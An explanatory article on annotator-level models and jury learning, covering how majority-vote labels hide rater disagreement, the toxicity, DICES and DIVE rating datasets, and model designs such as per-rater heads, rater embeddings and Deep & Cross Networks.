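# Annotator-level models and jury learning: choosing whose ratings count after the data are collected

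## What a majority label hides

An annotator-level model predicts how one particular person would judge a new item, such as whether that person would call a comment toxic or a chatbot's reply unsafe. Researchers build such models because many AI systems learn from human judgments, and people often judge the same item differently. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known use of these models, called jury learning. Whoever runs the system picks a set of people from those who supplied the ratings, the model predicts how each of them would judge a new item, and the system combines these predictions to reach a decision.

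Developers usually remove disagreement before training starts. They pay several people, called raters or annotators, to judge each item. All the raters in a dataset make up its rater pool. The developers then merge the answers into one aggregated label per item, by majority vote or, for numerical ratings, by taking the mean or median. They train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to reproduce these labels, and test it against the aggregated labels of new items. Individual answers play no part after the merge. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) points out that most datasets include only the aggregated labels, so outsiders usually cannot recover the individual answers.

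Majority voting works well for questions that have a checkable answer. If four raters see a cat in a photograph and the fifth clicks the wrong button, the vote corrects the error. There are also more careful methods. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace one family of them to a 1979 procedure by Dawid and Skene, which assumes that each item has a single hidden true label and estimates from the data how often each rater gets it wrong. But all of these methods assume that there is a right answer and that raters who dissent from it are mistaken, which is a strong assumption for a question like "is this comment toxic?"

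### One comment, five scores

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, paid 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a scale from 0 ("not at all toxic") to 4 ("extremely toxic"), at a dollar per batch of twenty. Each of the 107,620 comments received five ratings, a compromise between cost and coverage. In a pilot with ten raters per comment, the running average came close to the ten-rater average within five ratings for 78% of comments, and within two for 37%.

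One of the comments, a tweet, compares another user unfavourably with somebody who "served" and calls that user "a weirdo making memes online all day". Raters A and B gave it a 3, C a 2, D a 1 and E a 0. Suppose a platform hides every comment with an average score of 2 or more.

| Whose scores count | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| All five, equally (3, 3, 2, 1, 0) | 1.8 | keep |
| Everyone except E | 2.25 | hide |
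| All five, but A and B count twice | 2.14 | hide |
| Only C, D and E | 1.0 | keep |

Each rater's score is the same in every row. Even when all five raters count equally, the outcome depends on how their scores are combined. The median is 2, so a platform that used medians, as Kumar and colleagues did, would hide the tweet.

Dissent does not fall at random across the rater pool, so a majority vote can overrule some groups more often than others. Kumar and colleagues estimated how a person's traits shift the odds of rating a random comment "moderately toxic" or worse, with the other traits in their model held fixed. The odds for LGBTQ+ participants were 1.64 times those for other participants, enough to raise a 30% chance to about 41%. The odds were 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who had not, and 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion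 was very important as for those to whom it was not important, though no single trait determined how someone would rate.

LGBTQ+ participants made up 16% of that pool. Drawing five raters at random from it for each comment would give LGBTQ+ people a majority on about 3 comments in 100. On the other 97, their view prevails only when enough of the other raters share it.

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* covers eight rating tasks from three datasets, and in many of them a significant proportion of raters had very low agreement scores (0 to 0.4) with the majority label. Some of these raters were presumably careless. But the paper also found that agreement with the majority could differ significantly between demographic groups, which carelessness alone explains poorly. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared models of each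 demographic group's safety judgments with a model trained on majority votes, and concluded that training on the majority labels would leave out samples that certain groups consider harmful. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of the literature on data annotation, calls majority voting a primary site of demographic discrimination. That claim is too strong for objective tasks such as labeling cat photographs, where majority voting does no harm, but the evidence on subjective tasks points the same way.

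### How the largest group gets into the classifier

*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al.) says that a classifier ends up reproducing the views of the largest group partly because annotators' labels are merged before training. If the merge removes the minority's labels, no model can learn them.

The other reason applies even if the developers keep every rating. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters find a comment acceptable and 30 do not, and that the model sees only the comment's text, so it must give one answer for everybody. Answering "acceptable" is wrong for 30 raters and answering "toxic" is wrong for 70. Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors, so it pushes the model towards "acceptable". Numerical scores reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the single guess with the smallest total squared error is the mean of all the scores, and the larger group has the most influence on the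 mean. So developers have to keep the raw ratings and also tell the model whose rating it is predicting.

### How much people disagree

Gordon and colleagues built jury learning on the toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected. They converted the five-step scale to a yes-or-no label by counting every score of 1 or more as "toxic", and found that two raters of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time. Under this rule the tweet above splits four to one, so 4 of its 10 possible pairs of raters disagree. Disagreement among five raters is highest when they split three to two, which puts 6 of the 10 pairs in disagreement. The 35.9% average is well over half of that maximum.

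All five raters gave the same score to only 15% of comments. Even among comments with a median score of "not at all toxic", all five agreed on that score for only 28%.

These numbers are probably too high for everyday online talk, because Kumar and colleagues oversampled contested comments. They scored candidate comments with Perspective, Google's automatic toxicity scorer, ran a pilot to find the score ranges where raters disagreed most, and then took more comments from those ranges. The numbers also depend on the cut-off. In their own analysis, Kumar and colleagues counted a rating as "toxic" only if it was 2 or higher, and by that rule the tweet's ratings split three to two.

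*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by some of the same people, is about how disagreement on this scale affects a classifier's reported quality. It re-examines five datasets, including another toxicity dataset, this one from Google's Jigsaw unit, with 1.8 million comments and between four and ten raters for each. One of the measures it reports for the Jigsaw data is ROC AUC, which Jigsaw had used in a public competition on the same data. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly drawn toxic item a higher score than a randomly drawn harmless one, so guessing earns 0.5 and perfect ranking earns 1. The best published model scored 0.95 against aggregated labels, which makes the problem look nearly solved. Gordon and colleagues wanted to compare each prediction with what the individual raters thought.

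To do that fairly, they first had to separate opinions from slips. Some raters had labeled the same comment twice, and sometimes they contradicted themselves. Two answers from one person differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so if *p* is the chance of a slip, the rate of self-contradiction should be 2*p*(1 − *p*). Among comments that 55 to 60% of raters had called toxic, raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which gives a *p* of about 18%. Removing that much noise shrinks the minority in a six-to-four vote from 40% to about a third of raters. They then drew ten corrected labels for every comment and scored the classifier against all ten.

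*Jury Learning* quotes a fall from 0.95 to 0.73 as the effect of properly counting non-majority labels, but the two scores belong to different classifiers. The 0.95 is the best published model's score. The 0.73 is the score of a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority answer, which would score 1.0 on the aggregated labels. Gordon and colleagues also rescored one real model with non-majority labels counted, and it fell from 0.973 to 0.726, so the summary is broadly fair.

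They treat 0.73 as the best that any classifier could achieve. That ceiling seems slightly too low, since a model that ranked comments by the share of raters who object could score somewhat higher on this measure than one that only answers yes or no. The figure also depends on the method used to estimate raters' slips; a second method, for datasets in which nobody rated anything twice, gave 0.81. Still, the contrast with less contested tasks is large. After the same correction, the hypothetical majority classifier kept an accuracy of 99.7% at identifying which meaning a word has in a sentence, but got only 62.6% at judging whether articles about climate were credible.

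### One label, a share, or a person

A model can predict three things about an item on which people disagree, and a 2025 competition shows all three. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition, in which teams predicted human disagreement on four datasets. In one dataset, the same four raters judged whether the two questions in each of 500 pairs mean the same thing, on a scale from −5 (not at all) to 5. One pair asks whether somebody has seen an alien craft and whether they have ever seen an alien. The four raters gave it −1, −3, 5 and 4.

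An ordinary model predicts one label. Here that is the average, 1.25, or "more or less the same", which describes none of the four people. A second kind of model predicts what fraction of raters will choose each score, in this case a quarter each for −3, −1, 4 and 5, so the split is visible. The third kind, the annotator-level model, predicts each rater's score, such as −1 for rater 1 and −3 for rater 2. Counting these individual predictions gives the shares, and averaging them gives the single label, but neither result is enough to recover the individual predictions.

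The share of raters who object to a comment doesn't show who they are. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 40 of 100 raters will find a comment toxic, and half of the raters are women. The 40 could be 20 women and 20 men, or they could all be women. The share is the same, but the difference matters a great deal to someone who runs a forum for women. Hiding every comment to which at least 30% of raters object would give minorities some protection, but it would protect every minority alike, including people whose objections have nothing to do with the forum. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon and colleagues argue that practitioners rarely need to know just how many people disagree, and more often need to know who disagrees and why.

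Developers could instead collect new ratings from the people whose judgment they want. Gordon and colleagues accept that this can work if the developers know in advance who those people are and can pay for a large dataset. But developers mostly rely on data that somebody else collected, and they may not know that a group they care about disagrees with the labels. With a model of each rater, they can find this out after the data are collected and change whose ratings count.

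Predicting individual raters is harder than predicting a crowd. In the contest's irony dataset, which had 506 raters, only the winning team predicted individual raters significantly better than a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer (28.9% error against 31.6%). Every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so Leonardelli and colleagues could not say how well the systems would predict new raters. However, the three best systems overall all predicted each rater's label first, then counted those predictions to estimate the share of raters choosing each label. The organisers take this as a sign that understanding individual raters also helps in predicting the crowd. They may be right, but three systems are weak evidence, especially since they also differed from the rest in other ways.

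Predicting each rater's labels can help or harm minorities, depending on how the predictions are used. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), an early paper on modelling each rater, argues that the approach is likely to preserve views that a majority vote sidelines. It also warns that a developer who only wants to match the majority label could use the same model to find the raters who dissent most often and give them less weight, leaving them with less influence than under a plain vote.

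### The process in four steps

Jury learning puts the individual predictions to work in a fixed order.

1. Collect. Several people rate each item, and the dataset keeps every rating together with an identifier for the rater. To choose jurors by group, it also needs their answers to a short survey about such things as age, gender and politics.
2. Predict each rater. A model learns from these records how every person in the pool would rate an item that none of them has seen, in much the way a film service guesses what a subscriber will like.
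3. Compose a jury. Somebody decides who gets the seats, either by naming individual raters or by setting numbers for groups, for example six women and six men.
4. Count. The system takes the predicted ratings of the people in those seats and combines them into a verdict, by majority vote or by averaging the scores.

In the table of the five raters, choosing a row is the third step and averaging is the fourth. A platform can repeat both steps for each new community, or even each new comment, without collecting more ratings.

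## The rating data: a few raters per item, or a hundred

Ratings from many people form a table, with a row for each rater and a column for each item. A cell holds a score if that rater judged that item and is blank otherwise. In the toxicity data used for jury learning, the column for the tweet about memes holds five scores and 17,275 blanks. An annotator-level model fills in the blanks with predictions.

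A research team with a fixed budget can collect sparse data, with a few ratings on each of many items, or dense data, with ratings from nearly every rater on a few items. This choice determines how much of a jury's verdict comes from real ratings and how much from a model's predictions.

### Half a million ratings, almost all blanks

Kumar and colleagues chose the sparse design. With 107,620 comments and 17,280 raters, the full table has almost 1.9 billion cells. They collected five ratings per comment, which fill 538,100 cells, or about 0.03% of the table. At a dollar for twenty ratings, those cost roughly $27,000 before fees, and filling the whole table would have cost about $93 million. Filling it would also have been impossible in practice, because participants took a median of 13 minutes to rate twenty comments and complete the questionnaire. At that pace, one person would need nearly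 1,200 hours to rate every comment.

The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They first answered questions about their attitudes to technology and toxic content, then rated twenty comments, and finally gave their demographic details. They could decline to answer any demographic question.

Gordon and colleagues report that each rater labeled at least 20 comments and a small fraction labeled more. The average is 31 comments per rater, so that fraction must have labeled far more than 20 each. If one rater in ten went beyond the minimum, those raters labeled about 130 comments each and supplied about 42% of all the ratings. A model therefore has a fairly large sample of ratings from a few raters but only twenty from each of the others.

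The survey data rarely allow a direct comparison of two raters. If the survey assigned comments at random, two people who rated twenty comments each had about a 1 in 270 chance of sharing even one. To judge whether rater A is stricter than rater B, a researcher usually has to rely on their scores for different comments.

The raters were also largely free to decide what they were rating. Before the main survey, Kumar and colleagues asked 300 people what they look for when deciding whether a post is "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic", with a separate group of 100 for each word. "Toxic" drew the broadest range of answers, from insults and threats to comments that were merely off-topic, so the researchers chose it. A broad word lets people apply their own standards, which suits a study of differing standards. But when two raters give a comment different scores from 0 to 4, the scores don't show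 whether they disagree about the comment or about what "toxic" means.

### Conversations meant to go wrong

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection with the opposite design. Researchers at Google and two British universities built DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) to study how people from different backgrounds judge the safety of a chatbot's replies. Its two parts, DICES-990 and DICES-350, are named after the number of conversations in each.

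The conversations come from a set of about 8,000 that people held with a chatbot during Google's work on LaMDA, a language model it described in 2022. Google had told these people to provoke the chatbot into an undesirable or unsafe answer. Each conversation has at most five turns. A rater reads the earlier turns for context and judges the chatbot's last reply.

Aroyo and colleagues asked raters a series of specific questions, whereas the toxicity survey asked for one score. The first question is whether the conversation is in English, comprehensible and on a familiar topic. The rest are about safety, and raters answer each with "No", "Yes" or "Unsure". DICES-350 has sixteen safety questions under five headings.

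| Heading | Questions | An example of what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 8 | medical, legal, financial or relationship advice |
| Unfair bias | 4 | hostility towards people for their beliefs |
| Misinformation | 1 | theories that are demonstrably false or outdated |
| Political affiliation | 1 | engaging in or downplaying a controversial topic |
| Policy violations | 2 | promoting brands, celebrities or products |

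Three of the headings also have an "other" option, for problems that the list leaves out, which brings the number of answers to nineteen. A fixed rule then turns the nineteen answers into one overall judgment for that rater:

1. If at least one answer is "Yes", the rater judged the conversation unsafe.
2. If no answer is "Yes" but at least one is "Unsure", the judgment is unsure.
3. If every answer is "No", the judgment is safe.

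This rule puts very different problems under one label. A rater who thinks the chatbot promoted a brand of shoes and a rater who thinks it explained how to hurt somebody both end up with "unsafe". The rule is also sensitive to mistakes. Someone who wrongly clicks "Yes" on one question in a hundred would label about 17% of harmless conversations unsafe, because each conversation gives nineteen chances to do so. The dataset keeps the separate answers, so a user who cares only about dangerous content, for example, can build a jury's verdict from the answers on that topic instead of the overall label.

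### Two pools, one of them complete

For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues crossed three age groups (Generation Z, millennials, and Generation X or older) with four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine and white). They wanted ten people in each of the twelve combinations, or 120 in all. They recruited 123, all in the United States, and each person rated all 350 conversations, which filled a table of 43,050 cells. At a median of about two minutes per conversation, the job takes almost twelve hours per person.

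The final pool of raters did not quite match the planned balance. Generation Z supplied 56 of the 123 raters instead of 40, and 16 raters were multiracial, a group the plan did not include. The pool was almost evenly split between women (62) and men (61).

DICES-990 is larger, but each of its 173 raters, 93 in India and 80 in the United States, judged only some of the 990 conversations, on 24 safety questions. The raw file has 72,103 rows, one for each time a rater judged a conversation, which is 42% of the possible pairs of rater and conversation. That is about 73 ratings per conversation, while the published range is 60 to 70. The published range is probably lower because it leaves out 13 raters whose work Aroyo and colleagues considered poor.

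DICES covers 1,340 conversations, which Aroyo and colleagues concede could be considered small. They report more than 2.5 million ratings, although the totals in their table add up to 2.42 million. Each rating is an answer to a single question, and raters answered several questions about each conversation. Counted by conversation, they made about 115,000 judgments, roughly a fifth of the number of ratings in the toxicity data.

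### The experts and the crowd

DICES-350 also has a "gold" label for each conversation. One of the Google trust-and-safety experts who write the guidelines for raters decided whether the conversation was safe, and a group of five experts then checked the decision. Aroyo and colleagues found that these labels differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of conversations.

In most of the disagreements, the expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's majority label was "safe". This happened on 30% of the conversations (about 105), and the reverse happened on 4% (about 14).

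The 105 cases are surprising, given how easily a rater's answers become "unsafe". For the crowd's label to be "safe", most raters had to answer "No" to all nineteen questions, so the typical rater saw no problem of any kind where the expert saw one. Overall, just over 60% of individual judgments were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Some of the gap may come from the majority threshold. If 45% of raters call a conversation unsafe, the majority label is still "safe". Counting a conversation as unsafe when at least 40% of raters object would bring some of the 105 into agreement with the experts, but it might also add to the 14. The rest of the gap presumably comes from training. The experts know the company's rules in detail, while a crowd worker may see nothing wrong with a chatbot that gives friendly financial advice. The file includes the experts' reasons for some of their labels, so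 somebody could check how often they cite a company rule like this.

A DICES jury can't include the experts, because they supplied one label per conversation and the dataset has no individual ratings from them. A company that wants its chatbot to follow the experts' standard can't count on meeting it by choosing different jurors, and would have to collect each expert's own ratings. A company that wants to know what its users would object to might reasonably prefer the crowd's ratings and treat the 105 conversations as a sign that its rules are stricter than its users are.

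### Who can become a juror

By the time a practitioner composes a jury, the people who collected the data have already decided a good deal.

The people who collect the ratings decide which traits a jury can be built on. Kumar and colleagues recorded gender, sexual orientation, race, age, education, politics, parenthood and the importance of religion, among other things, so a moderator can ask for six conservative and six liberal jurors. That is impossible with DICES. The questionnaire in Aroyo and colleagues' appendix covers gender, race, age, education, sexual orientation, disability, native language and whether the rater is transgender, but not politics or religion, even though 14% of the conversations in DICES-350 are on political topics.

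The version of DICES-350 available through TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, lists only four traits for each rater: gender, race, age group and education. The pool may well have included enough disabled raters for a jury, but a user of the file can't identify them. Because there were only 123 raters, publishing every trait could have made some of them identifiable, which may be why the file omits the other traits. The main field for race merges the questionnaire's eight groups into five, although a second field keeps the raters' original answers.

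Recruitment decides how many raters of each kind are in the pool, and therefore whose views a majority vote reflects. About 71% of the toxicity raters described themselves as white and non-Hispanic, so a plain majority vote in that data is the verdict of a mostly white jury. In DICES-350, 30 of the 123 raters are white and 29 are Black, so a plain majority vote is the verdict of a jury with nearly equal numbers of white and Black members. Neither vote is neutral, and both pools exclude people whom no choice of jury can add. The toxicity raters, for example, were all adults living in the United States, and at least 95% of their earlier work on the site had been approved. A platform in Nigeria could not reweight them to get a jury that included residents of Nigeria.

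After DICES-350 was complete, Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for low-quality work, leaving 104. Warning signs included suspiciously short working times and giving every conversation the same label. To find the fast workers, they computed how often each rater took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time.

Some filtering of this kind is necessary, because raters who click through without reading would add noise to every jury they sat on. But the same signs can reflect a real opinion. A rater who calls all 350 conversations safe may not have read them, or may sincerely believe that a chatbot's words don't endanger anyone. Jury learning is supposed to keep the second kind of rater. Aroyo and colleagues write that telling sincere beliefs from rater error needs more work.

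The removals were also uneven. Based on the published counts before and after, 14 of the 61 men were removed (23%), compared with 5 of the 62 women (8%). None of the 22 Latine raters were removed, while every other ethnic group lost at least three people. With 19 removals, chance could explain part of these differences. The pool went from half male to 45% male without anyone choosing that composition.

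Removing 19 of the 123 raters can change the majority verdict on a conversation. Suppose that 55 of the remaining 104 call it unsafe and the others call it safe, so the verdict is "unsafe". If all 19 removed raters had called it safe, including them would change the verdict to "safe", with 55 of 123 raters calling it unsafe. The same reversal would happen if anywhere from 53 to 61 of the 104 had called it unsafe.

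Users of the data have to make this decision again, perhaps without noticing. The TensorFlow copy contains all 43,050 rows, including those of the 19, and has no column that marks them. A user could try to redo the filtering from the recorded time each rater took, but Aroyo and colleagues picked out the poor raters partly by hand. In *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) published a machine-readable description of DICES-350, which includes the removal of 19 raters and the demographic make-up of the remaining 104. Anyone who relies on that description but loads the full file is using a larger pool, with a higher proportion of men, than the one described.

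Kumar and colleagues handled unreliable raters differently. At the end of the survey, they asked participants which term it had used throughout ("toxic"), and they also screened participants' written definitions of toxic content. They kept recruiting until every comment had five ratings, replacing any participants they rejected. In their small pilot on terminology, 225 of the 300 responses passed the attention checks. If close to a quarter also failed in the main survey, the filter shaped the pool there at least as much as it did in DICES.

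### Counting a jury without a model

In dense data, a researcher can count a jury's verdict directly, without a model. To find out what six women and six men think of a conversation in DICES-350, the researcher draws six of the 57 remaining women and six of the 47 remaining men and counts their answers. The researcher can repeat this with thousands of different juries, and can also hide some of the ratings, have a model predict them, and compare the predicted verdict with the counted one. With five ratings per comment, this comparison is impossible because there are never twelve real votes to count.

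In real ratings, five raters can also reach a different majority from the full panel. If 40% of the panel considers a conversation unsafe, the full panel's majority is "safe", but five raters picked at random would have an unsafe majority about 32% of the time. In a sparse dataset, a conversation like this may get either label, and nothing in the data shows that it was a close call.

But counting the panel's ratings gives a verdict only for the 350 conversations in the table. For a new conversation, someone has to reconvene the panel or use a model. Reconvening the panel takes about four hours of work in total, if each of the 123 people spends two minutes. The 350 conversations were all attempts to trip up one chatbot, so a model trained on them would have few examples of what people ordinarily write to chatbots or how newer ones reply.

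Dense pools are also small, which limits the juries they can supply. The plan for DICES-350 put ten people in each group defined by age and ethnicity, too few for a jury of twelve older Asian raters. Splitting a group by gender leaves about five people. Kumar and colleagues' pool has about 2,800 LGBTQ+ raters and can supply far narrower groups.

In the sparse data, however, almost all of those people's votes are predictions. If comments were assigned to raters at random, about 42% of the comments had no LGBTQ+ rater, since each of the five raters had an 84% chance of not being LGBTQ+. A jury of twelve LGBTQ+ people can still rule on these comments, but the model predicts all twelve votes. Broad coverage makes the model worth training, because so many comments contain far more kinds of insult than a few hundred conversations could.

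### DIVE: full by group, sparse by person

A team can also assign raters so that each item gets a balanced panel but no one has to judge every item. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Whose View of Safety?* for systems that generate images from written prompts. Their dataset, DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation), has 1,000 prompt-image pairs.

Rastogi and colleagues took DIVE's prompt-image pairs from a public contest in which people tried to get image generators to produce unsafe images, and they favoured pairs on which earlier judges had split. Each pair already had one judgment from the contestant, who had submitted it as unsafe, and five from raters trained in safety policy. Where a combination of topic and type of harm had more than enough pairs, they first took those with a three-three split. Like the toxicity data, DIVE therefore probably overstates how much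 people disagree about everyday material. DICES may do so too, because it includes deliberate provocations.

The pool has 30 cells, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. Rastogi and colleagues recruited 23 to 25 people for each cell through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. They divided the 1,000 pairs among the people in each cell, about 50 per person, and paid each person $22.50 for a session that lasted 37 minutes on average. Raters scored on a five-point scale how harmful they found the image and, separately, how harmful others might find it. They could also answer "unsure" or add a comment. Rastogi and colleagues used attention checks to identify low-quality raters, whom they left out of their main results but kept in the dataset. The main results use ratings from 637 people.

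| Dataset | Items | Raters | Ratings per item | Items per rater | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (Kumar and colleagues) | 107,620 | 17,280 | 5 | 31 on average | 0.03% |
| DIVE, main results | 1,000 | 637 | about 32 | about 50 | 5% |
| DICES-990, all raters | 990 | 173 | about 73 | about 417 | 42% |
| DICES-350, all raters | 350 | 123 | 123 | 350 | 100% |

DIVE is closer to the sparse end, since 95% of the cells in its table of individual raters and items are blank. But each of its 30 groups rated 936 of the 1,000 pairs on average, so the data are nearly complete by group. A jury with one seat per group can judge most images with few or no predicted votes, though its members change from image to image. Keeping the same thirty people for every image would require a model to predict about 95% of their votes from about fifty ratings per person.

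## How a model predicts one rater's judgment

To fill in a blank cell of the ratings table, a model has to combine what the item is like with how the rater tends to judge. Here yᵢⱼ is the score that rater j gave item i, and ŷᵢⱼ is the model's prediction of it. Researchers have built such models in several ways, which differ mostly in how much the model stores about each rater and how much it relies on data from other raters.

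### Why models of rater error do not help

The procedure that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 keeps a record for each rater, so it looks at first like an annotator-level model. The record, aⱼ, holds rater j's error rates. For a yes-or-no question it contains two numbers: how often the rater says "toxic" when a comment really is toxic, and how often when it isn't. Xu and Jurgens give the general formula. With two possible labels, the probability of all the ratings of item i is

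p(toxic) × Πⱼ p(yᵢⱼ | toxic, aⱼ) + p(not toxic) × Πⱼ p(yᵢⱼ | not toxic, aⱼ)

Here p(toxic) is the share of comments that are toxic, the bar means "given", and Πⱼ means multiplying over everyone who rated the item. The procedure searches for the error rates that make the ratings in the whole dataset most probable.

If scores of 2 or more count as "toxic", A, B and C rate the tweet about memes toxic and D and E don't. Suppose half of all comments are toxic and every rater is right 80% of the time. The probability of these five ratings is then 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.0205 if the tweet is toxic and 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.0051 if it isn't, so the tweet is toxic with a probability of 80%. If D and E are right 95% of the time instead, that probability drops to 15%, because their two ratings now outweigh the other three.

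Because nobody knows the error rates in advance, the computer can start from the majority labels, count how often each rater departs from them, recalculate the labels using those counts, and repeat until the results stop changing. This works well for finding careless raters, but on contested questions it wrongly treats disagreement as error. Suppose 30 of 100 raters object to comments that mock religion. The calculation will probably label these comments "not toxic" and record the 30 raters as prone to false alarms. Because the error rates take no account of subject matter, those raters' votes will then count for less on every other topic too.

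The basic model also ignores the comment's text. If a new comment has no ratings, the model can't infer its hidden label, so it can't predict how rater D would answer. Later versions fix some of this. Xu and Jurgens describe one that adds a text classifier as an extra rater, and another from 2025 that infers a separate label for each demographic group. But a jury needs a prediction of what each juror would say, and these models still treat a juror's disagreement as an error about either the true label or the group's true label.

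### One output per rater

*Dealing with Disagreements* drops the hidden label and treats each rater's judgments as a separate task. A text encoder, which is a neural network already trained on large amounts of writing, turns item i into a list of 768 numbers, hᵢ. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each rater then has a "head", a small layer of weights that converts this list into that person's answer. For a single score, the head of rater j computes

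ŷᵢⱼ = wⱼ · hᵢ + bⱼ

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The list wⱼ holds 768 weights, one for each number in hᵢ, and bⱼ is a constant that raises or lowers all the rater's scores. A large positive weight raises the rater's score when the corresponding feature of the text is strong. For yes-or-no labels, as in the paper's experiments, each head has two outputs, which a further step turns into probabilities.

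Training adjusts the encoder and all the heads together to make this total small:

Σᵢ Σⱼ ∈ Rᵢ ℓ(yᵢⱼ, ŷᵢⱼ)

Rᵢ is the set of people who rated item i, and ℓ is a penalty for the gap between the real and the predicted answer. Blank cells add nothing to the total. One of the datasets, the Gab Hate Corpus, has 27,665 social media posts and 18 raters, with about three ratings per post. Training on a typical post therefore adjusts only three of the 18 heads. It also adjusts the encoder, which all the heads share, so each rater's predictions benefit from posts that rater didn't rate.

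The paper compared this design with training a separate model for each rater. The separate models took 158 minutes to train, against 22 for the shared encoder. When their combined vote was used to predict the majority label, it had an F1 score of 53.5, compared with 59.5 for the heads on a shared encoder and 57.3 for an ordinary model trained on majority labels. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of hateful posts a model finds with the share of the posts it flags that are hateful.)

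Statisticians call the shared design partial pooling. The model estimates each rater separately but borrows information from the others. With no pooling, it would use only a person's own ratings, whether there were twenty or two thousand, and with full pooling it would predict the same opinion for everyone. Xu and Jurgens find that the most successful models of disagreement use partial pooling.

In the other six tasks, 82 raters judged whether Reddit comments expressed anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. The heads predicted the majority label better than the ordinary model on only two of the six emotions. After the 29 raters with fewer than 1,000 ratings were removed, the heads did better on four, but the scores overlapped so much both times that neither count means much. The heads probably did poorly because they had too few positive examples. On average, raters found fear in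 1.6% of comments, so someone with 100 ratings would have marked it once or twice, and some heads had no positive examples of their emotion.

That is a bad sign for the toxicity data, where most people rated twenty comments. *Dealing with Disagreements* warns that training thousands of heads would take a lot of computation. The memory needed is moderate, though, because at 769 numbers per head, the 17,280 toxicity raters would need about 13 million numbers, roughly a tenth of the size of a common text encoder. The more serious difficulty is that twenty ratings are too few to determine 769 numbers.

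### A short list of numbers for each rater

A rater embedding replaces the head with a much shorter list of numbers, eⱼ, and one network serves everybody. In the notation of Xu and Jurgens, the model computes

p(yᵢⱼ | hᵢ, eⱼ) = Softmax(φ(hᵢ, eⱼ))

The function φ is a network that takes the text's numbers and the rater's numbers, eⱼ, and produces a value for each possible answer. Softmax turns those values into probabilities that add up to 1. The numbers in eⱼ start out random, and training adjusts them to help predict the rater's answers, so nobody decides what they stand for. Two people who judge alike tend to end up with similar numbers, so what the network learns from one carries over to the other.

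The choice of φ matters more than it may seem. Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025), in *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, describe two existing designs. AART, by Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), simply adds the lists together, hᵢ + eⱼ, and passes the sum to a classifier that all raters share. If that classifier is a single linear layer with weights v, its output is

v · (hᵢ + eⱼ) = v · hᵢ + v · eⱼ

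The rater's part, v · eⱼ, is the same for every text, so the model can represent a strict or lenient rater but not one who is strict about religion and relaxed about swearing. To do that, the classifier needs at least one additional nonlinear layer. The other design, by Deng and colleagues (2023), adds two lists of numbers for each rater, one for the person and one for their labeling habits. It multiplies each list by a weight that depends on the sentence, so the same list can count heavily for one text and hardly at all for another.

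### Jury learning's network

Gordon and colleagues took their design from recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. Such a system also has many people, few ratings from each, and tastes that follow group patterns only in part. Their network takes in three kinds of embedding:

- The text embedding comes from BERTweet, an encoder trained on English tweets.
- The rater embedding has 32 numbers for each person, about 550,000 for the whole pool.
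- The group embeddings cover answers to the survey, such as a gender or a political affiliation. Everyone who gave the same answer shares the same numbers.

The group embeddings help when a person has rated very little, because they draw on the ratings of everyone in the group. The rater embedding lets the model learn where a person's ratings differ from those of their groups. Gordon and colleagues join all the lists end to end into one list, x₀, and feed it into a Deep & Cross Network.

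Wang, Fu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep & Cross Network for Ad Click Predictions*, designed this network to estimate whether somebody will click on an advertisement. Clicks depend on combinations, such as a certain country together with a certain product, and engineers used to pick out the useful combinations by hand. The network finds them by multiplying its inputs with one another. Each cross layer computes

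xₗ₊₁ = x₀ (xₗ · wₗ) + bₗ + xₗ

Here xₗ is the list that enters layer l, and xₗ₊₁ is the list that leaves it. Training sets the weights wₗ and constants bₗ. The product xₗ · wₗ is a single number, which multiplies every number in the original list x₀. The layer then adds its input xₗ back, so that nothing from earlier layers is lost.

A simplified version with two inputs shows why this is useful. Let the input be x₀ = (t, r), where t measures how strongly a comment mocks religion and r measures how much a rater minds such mockery. In the real network, no single number has such a clear meaning. If w = (0, 1) and b = 0, then x₀ · w = r, and the layer's first output is t × r + t.

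| Comment | Rater minds a lot (r = 1) | Indifferent (r = 0) | Enjoys it (r = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mocks religion (t = 0.8) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Does not (t = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rater's attitude changes the result only when the comment contains something that attitude bears on, a pattern that adding t and r could not produce. Each further layer multiplies by the input x₀ once more, so the three layers that Gordon and colleagues used can form products of up to four inputs, such as a feature of the text, a rater, a gender and a political affiliation.

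The toy example also shows a weakness that *xDeepFM* (2018) points out. The layer's complete output, (t × r + t, r × r + r), is the input (t, r) multiplied by 1 + r. Without the constants bₗ, the output of every cross layer of this kind is the original list multiplied by a single number. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2021 revision, DCN V2, that replaces the list of weights with a full matrix, so different parts of the input can have different multipliers.

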